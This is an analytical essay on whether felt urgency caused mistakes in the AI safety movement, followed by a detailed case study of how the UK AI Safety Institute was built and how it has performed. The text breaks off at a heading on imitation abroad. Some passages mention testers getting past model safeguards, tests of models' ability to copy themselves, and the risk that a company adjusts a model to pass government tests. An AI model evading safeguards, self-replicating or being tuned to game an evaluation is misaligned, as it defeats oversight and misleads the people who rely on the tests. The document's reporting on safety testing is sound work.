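# Fast AI safety actions later credited as successes

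## What does it mean to blame urgency for the AI safety movement's mistakes?

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, nonprofit organisations, donors and policy advocates who try to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. Some critics, and quite a few of the movement's own members, think it has made bad decisions because its members felt they had very little time. Yet people also credit some very quick actions on AI safety with success. In 2023, for example, the British government set up a body to test AI systems for dangerous abilities and hosted the first global summit on AI safety, each within months. The critics make different claims about urgency, and whether such cases count against them depends on the claim.

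### Who is in a hurry, and why

The movement grew out of two overlapping communities: the rationalists, who gathered online around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking, and the effective altruists, who use quantitative reasoning to work out how to do the most good. AI safety is distinct from effective altruism, but it got a lot of its early talent and money from there, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), and the two still share donors. Members disagree about most practical questions. Some campaign for a halt to AI development, while others work at the companies building it. So "the movement's mistakes" are decisions made by particular people, and other members may have opposed them at the time.

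Many members do think the decisive years may be close. They call their forecasts "timelines", but they differ on what counts as a short one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* uses the phrase for a world in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027. Others have later dates in mind. In mid-2025, a veteran of the rationalist community who writes as Valentine proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that people reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 still looked much like the present. A commenter objected that most acquaintances with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. Someone who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied with an estimate of a 50% chance by the end of 2028.

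There are several reasons for such dates. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) points out that the people building the most capable systems expect transformative abilities within a few years. Investors have also been paying for ever larger training runs, and commenters on Valentine's post expected that growth to slow around 2030, which makes the years before then look unusually dangerous. It may also make sense to plan as though the danger were near, because only present action can help if it is, whereas a distant danger leaves time to deal with it later. Finally, *Have we already lost?* (2026), a member's retrospective, describes AI as advancing along the more aggressive timelines.

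### The critique as a chain

Urgency, in what follows, is the belief that little time remains to act, together with the pressure that comes with that belief. The urgency critique is the claim that felt urgency caused or worsened mistakes by people trying to reduce AI risk. The decisions that critics of the movement name include the founding of OpenAI and of Anthropic, and the failed attempt in 2023 to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. In its strongest form the critique runs like this:

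1. People who believe that little time remains feel pressure to act now.
2. Under that pressure they deliberate less, consult fewer people and accept risks they would otherwise refuse.
3. Their decisions are therefore worse than the ones they would have made without the pressure.

Someone can be right that time is short and still choose badly because of how urgent it feels.

The best testimony for the second step comes from insiders. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. In 2023 Elmore put the chance of the worst outcomes at 20 to 40%. By November 2024 the figure felt more like 60%, and in *Cutting AI Safety down to size* (2024) Elmore attributed the rise partly to events but mainly to a year of feeling scared and powerless. By Elmore's own account, then, fear changed an estimate on which other decisions rest. A week earlier, in *Freaking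 out about x-risk doesn't help* (2024), Elmore had described what urgency did to volunteers. Many lost patience with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation. They preferred to hope for a viral video, which one person can make in days but which rarely achieves much. They took Elmore's plan, which looked three to six years further ahead, as a sign that Elmore wasn't taking the problem seriously.

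Valentine's account is harsher on consultation and risk. Valentine thought two decades of frightening people into action had produced "the ends justify the means" thinking, deceit about what some projects were for, and a habit of dismissing outsiders as not worth hearing. Political scientists describe a related pattern in governments called securitisation, in which an actor presents an issue as a threat to survival to justify exceptional measures. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* lists the usual elements as an existential threat, a sense of urgency and a readiness to bypass established norms. A government might, for example, skip consulting the people affected.

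A commenter on Valentine's post argued that urgency can lead to mistakes even when it clouds nobody's judgment. Suppose every funder believes, correctly, that advanced AI will probably arrive within ten years. Each funds the projects at the top of its own list, all of which would help within ten years, and nobody funds a project that would help in thirty. The combined portfolio is bad even though each funder reasoned soundly.

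Some members, however, report that their timelines hardly affect them. One commenter had worked about as hard as possible since 2015 and expected to do the same if their timeline were five years shorter or fifteen years longer. Elmore and Valentine also write from experience, and neither compares hurried decisions with unhurried ones. Each step from urgency to mistakes is plausible, but these essays do not show how often urgency leads to mistakes or how much harm results.

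Urgency is also easy to confuse with speed and earliness. Speed is the time an action takes from decision to completion, whatever the actors feel. Earliness is acting before others do, or before a harm arrives, and an early action can proceed slowly. A family might notice a loose roof tile in June and call a roofer that week, months before the autumn rain. If the roofer finishes in a morning, the family has acted early and fast without feeling any urgency. Their neighbours ignore their own loose tile until a storm in November, when they feel plenty of urgency and hire the first firm that answers the phone. They have acted late, and they still wait three weeks for a bad repair.

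People can decide something quickly without feeling hurried, so critics and defenders of urgency both need to show more than speed. A fast action that went well is evidence about urgency only if the people involved felt pressed and the pressure helped the action succeed. Elmore, for example, objects to urgency but not to early action, and wants timing to depend on when people can intervene rather than on a predicted date of doom.

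### When an emergency justifies cutting corners

Urgency is sometimes the right response, so anyone who blames it for mistakes needs to explain when it is not. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, offered an explanation in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (July 2022). She had met people who were putting parts of normal life on hold because they saw AI risk as an emergency, and she proposed two principles for deciding how far to go.

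The first principle is that the time-scale matters. People can raise their output for a while by skipping meals, sleep and exercise, running up credit card debt, and calling in favours, all of which borrow from the future. Losing a night's sleep may be worthwhile for someone trying to fix a problem within five hours, but someone with a year to fix it will probably do better to sleep as usual. The time-scale differs for each resource, but in general a short emergency can justify suspending much of normal life, while life during a long one should look closer to normal. Valentine makes the same point by comparing two houses. Alarm helps people trapped in a burning house, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, constant alarm exhausts them without helping them escape.

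The second principle is that it matters how well one knows what would fix the problem. Reading widely, making friends and learning odd skills build what Salamon calls general-purpose capacities. Someone who will certainly lose their home without the next mortgage payment knows that money would fix the problem, and can sensibly sacrifice those capacities to work over-long hours at a mind-numbing job. Without such knowledge, the sacrifice is usually a mistake, even when the problem is very important and time is short, because general capacities are then more likely to prove useful than whatever the person would gain by giving them up.

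A near deadline does not by itself justify sacrificing long-term abilities. Salamon was unsure about AI's time-scale and would not have been surprised by a peak of danger in a couple of years or in more than thirty. The conclusion that people should mostly build long-term capacities rested more on the second principle, that "our maps are not accurate". Salamon made an exception for obviously useful work that people could do without burning out, and allowed that an emergency can also be a wake-up call that clears away stale habits. People can tell a wake-up call from a panic by whether someone's behaviour has become unusually good or unusually bad for their long-term abilities. A reader who later reviewed the essay admitted to finding emergencies attractive because in a fire every move is forced and there are no hard evaluations to make, which suggests how urgency could crowd out deliberation.

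Salamon was writing about individuals, and mainly about burnout and the loss of serious hobbies and interests. Extending the principles to governments and charities seems reasonable, since organisations can also borrow from the future by hiring without proper checks, skipping consultation or using up the goodwill of allies. But how the second principle applies depends on the problem. Nobody in 2023 had an accurate map of how to make very advanced AI safe. Recruiting a team of specialists and giving them a budget is a much better understood problem, and haste there may do less harm.

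### Haste or bad strategy?

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, by Ben Landau-Taylor (Palladium Magazine, 31 January 2025), is the best-known recent attack on the movement's record. It argues that people who wanted to slow AI down have sped it up, because they spread the belief that superintelligent AI was achievable and immensely powerful, which inspired entrepreneurs to build it. DeepMind met its first investor at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute, and movement leaders then backed a recruiting pipeline from the movement into the leading AI companies. Landau-Taylor expects the same message to affect governments in the same way. He predicts that an American government persuaded that AI is decisive will fund it for military purposes, as it has done with other powerful technologies.

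Landau-Taylor also criticizes the goal of "buying time". Delay helps only if society will handle the technology better later, and Landau-Taylor thinks American institutions are getting worse. Judging whether a delay is good would require knowing when superintelligence is coming and how competent institutions will be then, and nobody knows either. Landau-Taylor therefore argues that people who fear AI would do better to repair institutions in general. The weakness in this argument is that many people want delay to allow more technical research, which tends to accumulate even while governments decline. The pace of progress since the essay was written also casts doubt on its claim that there was no reason to expect superintelligence soon.

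People inside the movement support much of the acceleration story. Valentine suspects that the Center for Applied Rationality's main contribution was helping to inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI. henryaj writes in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026) that two early effective altruists, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, co-invented a training method that was meant to make AI systems safer but also made those systems useful assistants.

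Very little of Landau-Taylor's essay concerns urgency. Landau-Taylor blames it by name only in the closing paragraph, describing the movement's urgency as "widely assumed but never justified" and saying that it leads many members to rush to do something, anything. Landau-Taylor makes a related point earlier, arguing that the movement is held together more by the belief that "Something Must Be Done" than by any idea of what to do, and that such movements tend to push half-baked programmes that soothe their members. The rest is about strategy, and the advocacy it describes was not especially hurried, since it went on for two decades. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two rationalist leaders why raising awareness would not simply encourage people to build the technology. Both already knew the objection, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm. If the essay is right, these people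 had years to think and still made a bad bet, which is a serious charge but a different one from acting too hastily.

Few other statements from 2025 and 2026 blame urgency by name, and the clearest of them is about persuasion. In *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency*, Konrad Seifert responds to an acquaintance who wanted to tell diplomats that humanity could be over in two or three years. Seifert argues that officials hear such warnings from dozens of causes and take their priorities from a handful of close colleagues. Outsiders get a hearing, Seifert says, by being patient and helping officials with their immediate problems. This is a criticism of urgency as a message, and it applies even to advocates who make their own decisions calmly.

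Elias Schmied's *A simple argument for trying less hard* (2026) comes closer to the chain, but it blames effort rather than urgency. Schmied argues that people working on the long-term future often cannot tell whether their work does good or harm. Regulation might raise the risk of war, for example, or safety research might speed AI up. Holden Karnofsky, for years one of the field's main funders, puts the odds of doing good at worse than 51 to 49. In Schmied's view, people in that position need clear judgment above all, and trying very hard damages it by encouraging motivated reasoning and leaving no slack for second thoughts. The post mentions urgency only in a footnote, as a reason such people might reasonably sacrifice more.

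Schmied's argument depends most on the claim that effort distorts judgment. Schmied cites no study for this and calls it well known in psychology. One commenter wondered whether individual bias matters if the group as a whole reasons well, as a court can reach a fair verdict after hearing two partisan lawyers. Schmied answered that nobody gets direct feedback about their effect on the long-term future, so nothing forces a mistaken group to stop.

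Other critics of the same period blame different things. Transformer's article blames insularity, and *Have we already lost?* blames its author's naivety about policy and a community that went "all-in" on Anthropic. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* (February 2025), Anton Leicht thinks the movement lacks political leverage and advises it to change course fast. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes the opposite complaint, that a sense of urgency is "largely absent from AI policy".

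### Later credit

Testing the critique against successes requires a standard for success. An action counts as a success here if a named source said, at least a year later, that it worked. Praise at a launch can only be about intentions, but after a year people can judge a new body by what it has or hasn't done.

The source's interests also matter. A minister who created an institution has a reason to speak well of it, as does an official who built it or a company that prefers its voluntary tests to a binding law. These people often know the most about what happened, so their accounts are useful, but they need support from evidence that an outsider can check. Praise from a political opponent, or from a campaigner who wanted something stronger, is better evidence. Even then, saying that an action worked is different from saying that it worked because it was quick.

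Claims that urgency caused mistakes need the same scrutiny as claims that it led to successes, since hindsight or self-interest may shape them too. Landau-Taylor published the story of the 2013 warning twelve years later, when it made the person who gave the warning look prescient. Elmore, who thinks urgency makes volunteers give up on protests, runs an organisation that needs them to keep turning up.

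## How did the UK build a government AI safety institute within months?

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) is a government team that examines frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) for dangerous abilities. Ministers launched it on 2 November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a temporary body that ministers had announced in March 2023 and that became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September.

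The UK government's launch notice, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, refers to "four months of building", counting from around the time the Taskforce's chair arrived in June. If the count starts in March, the institute took nearly eight months to build. Even that is fast for a new public body, but some of what the institute needed took much longer, and it still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

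| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | Ministers commit an initial £100 million to the Taskforce | |
| 24 May 2023 | Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 30 days |
| 12 June 2023 | Sunak announces that the three companies have promised access to their models | 19 days |
| 18 June 2023 | The government names Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair | 6 days |
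| 7 September 2023 | Hogarth publishes the first progress report | 81 days |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak announces that the UK will set up AISI | 49 days |
| 30 October 2023 | Hogarth publishes the second progress report | 4 days |
| 2 November 2023 | AISI launches as the Bletchley Park summit ends | 3 days |
| 5 February 2024 | Hogarth publishes the third progress report | 95 days |
| May 2024 | Hogarth publishes the fourth progress report | about 15 weeks |

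### A budget that changed purpose

The organisers could build on £100 million that ministers had already announced, mostly to promote growth. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, ministers said they wanted "sovereign" British capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and wanted businesses and public services to use them. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure and public-service procurement and expected the first pilots within six months. They also mentioned safety, largely as a way to earn the trust needed for adoption.

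Seven weeks later, the emphasis had shifted to safety. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) presented the same £100 million as "more funding to AI safety than any other government". By September, Hogarth was describing the mission as building a research team that could evaluate risks at the frontier. In November, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding policy paper, gave AISI the safety research. The department kept the Taskforce's other jobs of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capability.

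Redirecting money that ministers have already announced is usually much easier than securing a new budget. Some of the speed therefore came from an earlier funding decision that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

### What the growth figures measure

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department that housed the Taskforce employed roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April and had three years of relevant experience. Hogarth tracked the team's growth by adding up its researchers' years of experience at the frontier of AI. The Taskforce put the total at over 50 in its first report, after 11 weeks of work (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), and at 150 in its second, seven weeks later (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

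Growth then slowed. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported that cumulative experience, the "core KPI", rose from 150 years in November to 168 in January. Hogarth also reported 23 technical researchers and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May the team had over 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had said that nobody in government could get AI oversight right. Hogarth quoted the remark and used the team's total years of experience to rebut it. The rise in that total from 3 to 150 shows that the government had found people who understood the technology, but it is a weak measure of what the team could do. One professor with twenty years of experience adds as much to the total as ten people with two years each, even though ten people can run more tests.

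The total also doesn't show how much time each person gave. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept a post at Oxford. David Krueger joined from Cambridge to help plan the research before the summit and had returned to academia by February. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth presented in October as a major recruit, had by then agreed to find "other ways of collaborating". Hogarth did not explain in his reports whether a part-time adviser counted in full, or what qualified as frontier experience. If the 168 years belonged to the 23 technical researchers, they averaged more than seven years each, which would mean they started in about 2016 on average, well before any model like ChatGPT existed.

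The Taskforce assembled a credible group of people within weeks, but it took most of a year to turn that group into a working test laboratory. At the November summit, the team gave short demonstrations of four kinds of risk, including misuse and loss of human control. By 5 February 2024 it had started pre-deployment testing, which checks models for dangerous abilities before their public release. In May it published its first technical results, from April tests of models that were already public, and reported that even basic tricks could get past the models' safeguards.

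### What saved time

Sunak's backing helped in practical ways. Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister as well as to the technology secretary. Sunak also released a senior aide, Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office, to become the Taskforce's director. Downing Street's data science team helped find computing power. Henry de Zoete, then Sunak's AI adviser, led the work to set up the institute and is now its director, according to his official UK government biography, *Henry De Zoete*.

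In the June speech, Sunak spoke of a "sense of urgency" about an economic opportunity that Britain might miss, which is not quite the urgency that critics of the AI safety movement have in mind. In the October speech that announced AISI, Sunak told the public that the most extreme risk was nothing to lose sleep over "right now". Hogarth sounded more like the movement, writing in September, eight weeks before the summit, that "time is of the essence". In October Hogarth added that a few companies would probably finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024. The team was thus working under a diplomatic deadline as well as a forecast about AI, and the deadline would have put the same pressure on people who thought the forecast was wrong.

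People from outside government ran much of the work. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes how quickly Sunak's government reached an understanding with the companies. Some organisers already knew the people involved, which helped. TIME reported elsewhere that Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI firms, helped design the Taskforce in spring 2023. Hogarth had founded a start-up and a venture capital fund, and had co-written an annual survey of AI since 2018.

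The government moved quickly, but it does not seem to have skipped the check for conflicts of interest, an obvious danger when an investor is in charge of public money. Hogarth agreed to measures that included selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe, and the government said these measures would take effect from the first day.

The Taskforce also drew on partner organisations. It named its first partners in September, had 11 by the end of October and over 20 by February. One of the first was ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems for the ability to copy themselves and act on their own. Another was the Center for AI Safety, which works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Some early recruits came from there and from Redwood Research, a similar nonprofit. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence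 Project, which designs ways for the public to help govern technology, joined on secondment.

These groups are part of the reason the Taskforce could move fast. People in and around the AI safety movement had spent years learning how to test models before any government asked them to, so the Taskforce could hire them or sign agreements with them instead of training its own specialists. A government that tried the same thing in 2018 would have found far fewer people with these skills.

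### A promise of access, and then the access

The companies' consent mattered more than anything the government could buy, because no British law required them to let officials test their models. Testing with a company's consent is called voluntary access. According to TIME, the meeting on 24 May began with polite talk about the economy before Sunak surprised the visitors by turning to the risks. By the end, all three chief executives had agreed to let the Taskforce test their latest models before release. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records only that they agreed to work closely with the Taskforce. Sunak made the promise public on 12 June, describing it as "early or priority access".

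Nobody had yet settled what those words meant. Officials asked for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who has them run the model and study its inner workings. The companies would not consider it, because they had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft and a concession to one government would invite the same request from others. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface. TIME reports that they privately admitted it had been a mistake to ask.

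If the tests ran on the companies' own computers, employees could watch them and perhaps adjust a model to pass. The two sides agreed that the companies would not log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not enter classified information. They could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that can plan advanced experiments on the first can do so on the second.

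Getting access to the companies' models took months, and ministers' public statements overstated the progress. On 26 October Sunak said that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". Four days later Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce was still working with them to secure it. In the new institute's founding policy paper, the government promised only to "seek" access. Hogarth confirmed in February that pre-deployment testing had begun, more than eight months after the meeting in Downing Street.

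This is probably the best example from the founding period of haste causing trouble. Officials announced a deal before they knew its terms, then strained relations with the companies by asking for too much. The damage seems to have been small. Announcing first also has some merit, because a company will find it awkward to back out of a promise it has let a prime minister praise in public. But the wording was vague enough that the companies could have technically kept the promise while giving very little.

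### The vaccine model

Ministers said from the start, in April 2023, that the Taskforce was "modelled on the success of the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce", which the government had created in 2020 to secure vaccines. The notice of Hogarth's appointment, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, said the new body would have the same "agility and delegated authority", so that the chair could take decisions quickly. Both chairs were venture capitalists who reported to the prime minister, and Ilott had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic.

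The comparison works for how the Taskforce was organised, but less well for its task. The vaccine team knew it needed enough doses of a vaccine that passed its trials, and it dealt with manufacturers who wanted to sell. In Anna Salamon's terms, it had a fairly accurate map of what would fix the problem. The AI team knew how to recruit specialists but had to invent much of what they would then do. Ilott and Jade Leung wrote in *Our First Year*, in November 2024, "There was no playbook for what an AI Safety Institute should be." By then Ilott directed the institute and Leung, who had come from OpenAI, was its chief technology officer. The AI companies also had nothing to sell to the Taskforce, and Hogarth, who could spend British money quickly under delegated authority, had no authority over a laboratory in San Francisco.

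### Hiring without an open competition

Hogarth said the hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. The Taskforce could not match what companies paid, so it emphasized the importance of the work. In July 2023, a potential recruit told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might get some good people but perhaps never someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director seven months later.

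A willing recruit still has to get through the civil service's hiring process. Departments must normally hire by fair and open competition, which means advertising a post, judging every applicant by the same criteria and appointing the best one. The rule makes it harder for ministers and officials to give jobs to their friends, and an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, enforces it. But the process is slow by the standards of the AI industry, where a candidate may go from application to first day at work in about a week.

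Under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, the Commission can exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the exemption lets someone take part in a government employment scheme. For senior posts, a department normally needs the Commission's approval before each such appointment. This protects the public, but a department that wants to hire several rare specialists has to make its case and wait for each one.

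AISI took this problem to the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, in 2024, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). AISI's parent department argued that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that it could not find the skills elsewhere in government. The department and the Commission then piloted Class Approvals, in which the Commission approves a type of appointment before the department knows whom it will appoint. The department can then make several appointments of that type without asking for permission each time. A related method, bulk approval, covers a group of people the department has already named.

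The approval covered a small number of people at first, in specified kinds of role, and it required AISI to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported regularly on whom it had hired, and the Commission checked that each appointment stayed within the limits. As its confidence grew, the Commission expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions the department could use. It also publishes the names of the senior appointees.

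One of those lists, the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2*, covers April to September 2025. Fifteen of its 33 entries are AISI appointments, including a head of testing and a head of alignment. They also include several software engineers, because the threshold can refer to salary as well as rank. All 15 appointments are temporary and last 24 months, so the institute has to replace these people or find another way to keep them before their terms end.

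The Commission says it has since extended the approach to other organisations. The 2025 list also includes a school-improvement adviser at the Department for Education, academics at the Foreign Office and lawyers at the competition regulator. However, all of them are on secondment, and the list does not separate class approvals from bulk ones, so it is hard to tell which of these bodies copied AISI.

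*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) lists bringing top technical talent into government among AISI's achievements. Its evidence is the Commission's own account, which gives no figures for how long hiring took before and after the change, and the Commission has an interest in appearing flexible. Security vetting also remains slow for some recruits, and the AI Security Institute tells applicants that clearance at the commonly required levels usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK.

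Class Approvals also came too late to explain the speed of 2023. That September, Hogarth insisted that the Taskforce followed "the same rules as the rest of government". Its early recruits included people on secondment and academics who kept their university posts, and it invited others to apply through a public form and job advertisements. In January 2024, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory was still circulating AISI vacancies that directed applicants to Civil Service Jobs, the government's ordinary recruitment site. The organisers assembled the first team without Class Approvals and arranged them later, when they needed to keep growing.

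### Starting without a statute

The decision to do without a new law probably saved the most time. A British department can hire researchers and pay for tests under its existing powers. The Taskforce was functionally part of its department. The department's most senior official answered for the money, the Treasury applied its usual spending controls, and ministers answered to Parliament. When the Taskforce became AISI, ministers promised, again without legislation, to continue its 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, provided it could show a continuing need.

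AISI would have needed new legislation to demand a model or stop a release, so the founding paper described it as "not a regulator". It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

Sunak (2023) defended this choice in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, saying "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate" and calling it "a point of principle" to encourage innovation. He also asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. On this view, AISI came first because it would supply the knowledge needed to write good legislation.

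Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the claim of ignorance "overly bleak" in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* (2023), published the same day. Mittelstadt argued that researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and mapping its social and ethical risks, so the government already knew enough to act. The Institute for Government (2023), a think tank, contrasted Sunak's energy abroad with light-touch regulation at home. Sunak had the stronger argument on one narrow point. In 2023 nobody had reliable tests for the most dangerous abilities, so a law requiring companies to pass such tests would have had little to refer to. But Parliament could have required companies to give the institute access without knowing what the tests would find.

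A change of government did not bring AISI legal powers. Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. That November, Ilott and Leung wrote that ministers planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, with its role defined by an act of Parliament, and called this a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. In January 2025, TIME found that no such bill had reached Parliament. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promising to "legislate wherever necessary". The government was still examining stronger legal protections at the time.

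A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work as invaluable in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but pointed out that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten critical gaps, because companies that cooperate voluntarily can stop, and AISI's access had already come under threat.

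The record only partly supports blaming the institute's lack of legal powers on its hurried start. Sunak opposed early regulation on principle and would probably not have given a slower-built institute legal powers either. Labour had more than two years to add them without undoing anything that Hogarth's team had built. The quick start may still have made it easier to delay adding them. Once companies were letting AISI test their models, ministers could point to a working arrangement and had less reason to confront firms whose investment they wanted.

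## Has the UK institute earned its reputation as a success?

By 2026 AISI had a reputation as the leading government body of its kind. Much of the praise comes from people who founded it, work for it or run the government it belongs to, but some comes from people with less reason to favour it. AISI's testing record supports a good part of that praise. There is far less evidence that the testing has made anyone safer. In September 2026 the White House also showed how easily AISI could lose access to the models it exists to test.

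### Who says it worked?

Two of the founders defended AISI in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in May 2026, two and a half years after the launch. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak said. That is a reason to have such a body, but not evidence of how well this one works. Hogarth, who still chairs the institute, had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by the time of the article it looked likely to reach $900 billion. Hogarth called the choice "expensive" but right. He probably believed in the work, since people rarely give up an investment like that for a job they think is pointless, but his belief was about what AISI could become.

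Andy Burnham, who became Labour prime minister in July 2026, has also praised AISI. He told a committee of MPs on 30 November that Sunak, a Conservative, deserved credit for establishing it. Burnham called it "a global asset", according to the transcript from Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. But Burnham's government owned the institute and planned to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, so a respected institute was useful to him regardless of who had founded it.

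Outsiders have been nearly as warm. In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, described AISI as "highly effective" and its creation as an increasingly shrewd bet. But every page they link to in support comes from the British state: the parent department's annual report, AISI's own blog, the Civil Service Commission and a government press notice. Taylor (2026) was more guarded in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in October, crediting AISI with keeping Britain in touch with the US and China while "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

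The best outside witness may be the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which called AISI's work invaluable that November. Four of its eleven members belong to opposition parties, and its praise is unlikely to be mere politeness, because members had felt ignored by AISI a few weeks earlier. In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's Labour chair, Liam Byrne (2026), complained that AISI had left a request to meet MPs unconfirmed for almost two months and had then offered a date when they would be away. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote. AISI appeared before the committee on 13 October.

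### What the testing has produced

AISI has done a lot of testing. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Its methods range from question sets that a computer can mark to experiments with human volunteers. In one experiment, people without scientific training tried to write a plan for laboratory work. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible plan than those who had only the internet.

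Because AISI repeated similar tests over time, it could also measure how fast models were changing. In late 2023 the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they succeeded over 40% of the time. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, although AISI saw no evidence of models trying to copy themselves unprompted. Newer models have since surpassed those figures, but the figures were still useful to officials, who had until then relied largely on measurements from companies with products to sell.

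Outsiders can check only part of the institute's work. The *Trends Report* mostly combines AISI's internal results and does not compare named models or developers, so readers can learn that safeguards vary a great deal between models, but not whose are weak. The institute also withholds the details of its most dangerous tests, with good reason, because they could help someone misuse a model.

Outsiders can judge AISI's software more easily. Inspect is AISI's free, open-source set of tools for building and running tests on AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the US. None of them has to, so their choice is decent evidence that Inspect is good.

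### Have companies changed anything?

AISI has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. Its team shares the results with the company that made the system. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told The New York Times that companies then try to fix the problem and report back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Davies said. AISI's parent department says the institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment testing.

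Finding a flaw in every system suggests that the testers are skilled, but also that any tester would have found something. The effort needed to find a flaw is more informative. The AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's. A difference that large matters because many people who would spend an hour trying to misuse a model would not spend a week.

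It is harder to say how much of the improvement AISI caused. Companies have their own safety teams, as well as commercial and legal reasons to avoid a scandal. Academics and other outside researchers also regularly find dangerous gaps, so companies would have learned of some of the weaknesses anyway. The best evidence would be a dated list of what AISI found and what each company then changed, but AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Davies's account is plausible, and Davies has seen the fixes, but Davies also leads the team whose work is in question.

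### Six days after Mythos

AISI's quickest known useful work was its testing of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic did not release the model publicly because it feared that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to receive the model for safety testing. It released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely, according to The New York Times.

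The timing mattered because hardly anyone else could check Anthropic's claims. A company that calls its own product too dangerous to release is warning people but also advertising the product's power. Banks, hospitals and governments had to decide how seriously to take the warning, and most could not test the model themselves. AISI had the staff to test it and nothing to sell. Slower findings would also soon have been out of date, since Anthropic already had a successor, Mythos 5, by June.

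By then AISI was testing models on long attacks as well as single techniques. Around the same time, it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network in much less than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker would usually need. A security manager can use results like that more easily than a score on a set of questions.

The six days run from Anthropic's announcement to AISI's publication, and the testers may have had the model for longer. Wide citation shows only that experts found the results worth reading, not that anyone repaired a network because of them. Even so, this is the best single example in AISI's favour. AISI gave the public an independent assessment while people were still deciding what to do, which a body founded after the announcement could not have done.

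It could do this only because Anthropic chose to hand over the model. Five months later, Anthropic withheld a later version, Mythos 5.1.

### Imitation abroad

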